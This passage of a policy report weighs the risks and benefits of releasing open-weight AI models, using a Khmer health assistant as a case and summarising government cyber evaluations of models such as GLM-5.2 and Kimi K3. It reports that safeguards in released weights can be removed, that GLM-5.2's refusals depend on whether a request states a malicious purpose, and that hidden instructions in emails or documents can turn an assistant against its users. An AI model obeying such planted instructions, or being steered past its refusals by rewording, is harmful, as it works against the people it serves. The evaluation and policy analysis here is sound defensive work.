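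| 9. Do no harm by design | Probably pass | The ministry tested the assistant and can complete all five headings |

The assistant fails the standard because of the company's secrecy, even though the ministry has tested it carefully. A rival assistant with fully open data could pass with weaker tests if its developer documented them. A donor comparing the two would need to see the nurses' results as well as the registry.

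A softer data rule might not help the ministry. The expert group's 2024 proposal would also exclude this assistant, because the Open Source AI Definition requires detailed information about the data and the company has given none. Governed access would help only if the company let approved people inspect its data. The choice of rule matters more for a diagnostic model whose developer fully describes its patient records but cannot publish them. That model fails the DPGA's current rule but could pass under the expert group's proposal.

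The ministry could instead rebuild the assistant on a model with open training data, after checking the licence on that data and testing the new model's Khmer. It could also nominate its 20,000 questions and answers as open data, as the expert group encouraged developers to do with their datasets. Other Khmer developers could then use them, even if the assistant never qualified.

The ministry could also use the assistant without having it listed as a digital public good. It should still meet the Standard's privacy requirements, because patients may type in their names and symptoms. The Digital Public Goods Alliance wants such safeguards in place during design and development, so the ministry would have to decide before launch whether to store the questions, who may read them and when to delete them.

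## Judging misuse risk and who bears it

An assistant that answers questions about vaccination in Khmer is unlikely to help a criminal much, but the general-purpose model underneath it might. If a model can help hospital staff find and fix a flaw in their software, it can also help an attacker find the flaw first. People in the field call this dual use. Anyone judging an open model therefore has to ask what others could do with the weights and who would be hurt.

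### Why a release is permanent

A company that offers a model as a service keeps it on its own machines, so it can watch for signs of an attack, close a customer's account, add safeguards when it discovers a weakness, or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. Copies of the model end up on private computers where nobody can monitor them, and people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards.

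A ministry wants the weights partly because nobody can take them away, but nobody can take away a criminal's copy either. The safeguards on a hosted model can also fail, as Fable 5's did, but the company can then respond, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do for copies already in use.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. To estimate it, a reviewer has to name a threat, find out what the attacker could do without the model, test what the model adds, and check which defences would still work. The threat has to be specific enough to test, such as "a gang with no specialist could steal files from a district health office" rather than "hackers could misuse it".

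A model's estimated misuse risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each cuts the cost of an attack by 30% compared with the one before. No single cut looks dramatic, but after the fifth, an attack costs only about 17% of the original amount (0.7⁵). A reviewer deciding on one model should compare it with what is already available, because rejecting it would not remove the others. A government planning its defences should also compare it with what was available at a fixed earlier date, or it will miss the cumulative change.

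### Cyberattack

Government evaluators have tested open models' hacking ability in some detail. In AISI's July results, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. A long run cost roughly $46, compared with $85 for the closed model.

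Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

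The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access. The restriction to weakly defended networks is limited reassurance for a ministry whose district offices have no security staff. On a harder test, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice. The strongest models succeeded in 20 cases on average.

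An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to measuring marginal risk. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai. It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have copied files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page with one of those versions.

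The threat here is that a criminal with a modest budget could use a web page to attack visitors through their browsers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models. GLM-5.3 needed neither and worked without human help. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, and the criminal still has to lure people to the page. The experiment took place offline, and the researchers could not repeat it with Chrome. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an open model has made one serious kind of attack cheaper and easier.

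Safeguards in the released models offer little protection. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack but stated no such purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The two results are compatible if refusals depend on the wording of the request. Both tests used the model as released, before anyone had tried to remove its safeguards.

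### Biological misuse and fraud

The main biological concern is that a model might help someone without specialist training produce a dangerous pathogen. Such a person can already read textbooks and scientific papers, so the model adds risk only if it supplies something they could not easily find or understand. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct, and someone with correct answers would still need to do much more to succeed in the laboratory.

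These results show that GLM-5.2 is less guarded, but not how much it would help an attacker. A better test would give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how well they handled a harmless task that needs similar skills. Because the worst outcome could be a pandemic, a developer has reason to run such a test before release even if the danger seems unlikely. Laboratory suppliers can also screen orders for dangerous material, a safeguard that would still work if the weights were public.

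None of these government tests measured fraud, so a reviewer has to rely more on reasoning. Suppose a gang impersonates a health ministry to collect bank details from Khmer speakers. It could already hire people to write the messages, or use a closed model until the company noticed and closed the gang's account. With an open model that writes excellent Khmer, the messages would cost little, and no company could cut off the gang's access. The fluency that makes the model useful to a clinic also makes a scam more convincing, so the risk grows with the benefit.

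But writing may be a small part of the gang's costs. If it spends $950 on moving stolen money for every $50 on writing, free text makes the fraud only 5% cheaper. Limits on transfers to new accounts would therefore still work, whichever model wrote the messages. A donor funding a language model could ask the country's banks which part of a scam is hardest for criminals before assuming that better text will cause much more fraud.

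### A timing example: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before others have similar tools. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published for Epoch AI on 16 October, estimates how long open models take to catch up. Adding six to seven months to April suggests a comparable open model in October or November 2026.

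That calculation assumes that open models are always about the same time behind, which may be wrong for an unusual model. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models follow the trend, they would need those seven months as well as the usual lag. The estimates then differ widely:

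| Assumption | Time after April 2026 | Comparable open model expected |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's lag, measured in July | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry's lag, measured in October | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry's lag plus the seven months in Ho's estimate | 13–14 months | May–June 2027 |

The lag also changes. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, and warned that its newer figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. A company might also build a comparable model and decide not to release the weights.

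So far the middle estimate looks roughly right. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, close to Mythos Preview's 165 but further below the 171 that the best closed models had reached by then (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some scores on the index come from only a few tests, however. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put 93 days behind the leading closed models. That estimate is based on general ability, so it does not settle whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at hacking.

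Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 has already crossed the Mythos threshold. In early October, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and argued that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical software flaws came to light in late October, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view but admitted being nervous about it.

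A rise in reported security flaws is ambiguous evidence of misuse, because defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws also report more of them. Successful attacks are a better measure, but victims may not report them or know which model the attacker used. A few weeks without reported attacks after a model's release are therefore weak evidence of how much harm it will eventually cause, though they do count against predictions of immediate disaster.

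### The case for release and the case for waiting

Supporters of release argue that defenders gain too. A ministry can run an open model privately to check its own software without sending the code abroad. The technical chief of Semgrep, a security company, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool in the company's test of finding a flaw that lets users open other people's records. The executive added that open models had not yet matched Mythos's most important abilities. A hospital with little money may benefit more from a cheap model that finds common flaws than from an expensive one that finds rare flaws.

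Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. An attacker needs only one computer that has missed the update. Releasing a model openly is therefore likely to help well-staffed organisations defend themselves sooner than it helps a district office with old software. A donor can reduce this disadvantage by paying for updates and security staff along with the model.

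Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders inspect it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and AISI notes that some safety research requires the weights. A developer could instead share the weights privately with approved researchers, which would allow many of the same tests. But the developer would then decide who inspects its model, and may not include a university in a poorer country.

Withholding models also concentrates power. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that organisations such as the US government got access to Mythos Preview first. SC Media reports that OpenAI likewise reserves the strongest defensive features of its GPT-5.6 model for approved users. These companies have a good reason to choose carefully, but they are deciding who can defend themselves first, and releasing the weights would weaken that control.

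Staged release is meant to keep some benefits of both approaches. A technical developer interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues suggested publishing research papers first, then offering the model as a service, and releasing the weights once people understood the risks better. Anthropic followed the early stages of this sequence by restricting access to Mythos Preview for two months before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. It has kept the weights of both private.

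Critics reply that other developers may not wait. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate whether to restrict Mythos. In the week the newsletter appeared, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks.

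A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, even if it cannot prevent eventual spread. The case for waiting is strongest when a model would be the first to make a dangerous ability freely available. It is weak for a Khmer assistant built on weights that anyone can already download, because the assistant adds little for an attacker. Developers who choose staged release should decide in advance which test results would stop them from publishing the weights, because otherwise the early stages may only postpone a release they have already decided on.

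### Who bears the risk

Developers of open models usually accept little legal responsibility for what users do. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim liability for damage. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's files, the victim has not agreed to the licence, so the disclaimer may not bind them. But to hold the developer liable, the victim would have to find out which model the criminal used, show that it caused the loss, and perhaps sue a company abroad, which few people could do.

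Developers may also know little about how others use their work. Stinckwich and colleagues note that open-source developers may not see themselves as responsible for harm when someone builds their model into a larger system.

An agency that deploys a model is easier to hold responsible. If the vaccination assistant gives a patient wrong advice, the health ministry is responsible because it chose the model, and it can correct the service. The ministry also has to protect the assistant from outsiders, who may hide instructions in an email or document to make it act against its users. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, but specially designed attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the American closed models. The ministry should repeat such tests after connecting the assistant to the ministry's records.

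Misuse of an open model can harm people who never chose or used it. Suppose a criminal in one country uses an open model to attack a land registry in another, where staff run an old browser and no national team can help them recover. The developer gains reputation or customers from the release, while the families whose land records disappear had no say in it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

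Weakly defended governments are plausible targets. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The attackers may have used a closed model, so the case is evidence of who can be harmed but doesn't show how much open release adds to the risk.

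Withholding a model also harms people. A large bank can pay for a closed security service or apply for early access, while a district hospital may have only what it can download. Well-funded attackers will probably find other tools. If developers withhold a model that reads local languages, clinics lose its benefits immediately, and the harm avoided may be small. If a model makes serious attacks much cheaper, withholding it can be the better choice, at least until software makers have had time to fix the worst flaws. In both cases, people in poorer countries can bear much of the harm, so their governments should have a say in the decision.

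The interviews by Stinckwich and colleagues suggest that such a discussion would cover more than misuse. Experts from rich countries worried about corporate power, deepfakes and scams. Those from developing countries spoke more about neglected languages and cultures, imported values, and who would maintain a system without a state behind it. Some also feared that reliance on imported AI would weaken local skills. The contrast is tentative because there were only about 20 interviewees, and a government interviewee from a developing country also warned about misuse of models without safeguards. Even so, a risk review that covered only hacking and biology would miss many of the interviewees' concerns.

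Stinckwich and colleagues recommend requiring published responsibility maps and means of redress for AI systems that qualify as digital public goods. For the Khmer assistant, the map could list the company that reports faults in the original model, the ministry team that checks answers, and the host that keeps patients' questions secure. It should also show where a patient can complain, how soon to expect a reply, and who can order a correction or compensation. The Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF had already listed clear responsibility and redress among the features of responsible AI in 2023.

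Such a map would help a patient who receives bad advice, because the ministry can be identified and held to its promises. It would not help the owner of a stolen land record if the attacker is anonymous and downloaded the weights from a public website. Donors could address that gap by funding emergency cyber support in countries that benefit little from a release but are still exposed to its risks. They could also ask developers to contribute, though no developer can track every copy of its model well enough to calculate its own share of the damage.

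The DPGA has little influence over the models that cause most concern. The most capable open-weight models generally lack the open training data required for a listing, but refusing to list them does not stop their spread. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 for its tests from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and an attacker could have done the same. Even a ministry that has no plans to use open AI has to protect its computers against attackers who use it.
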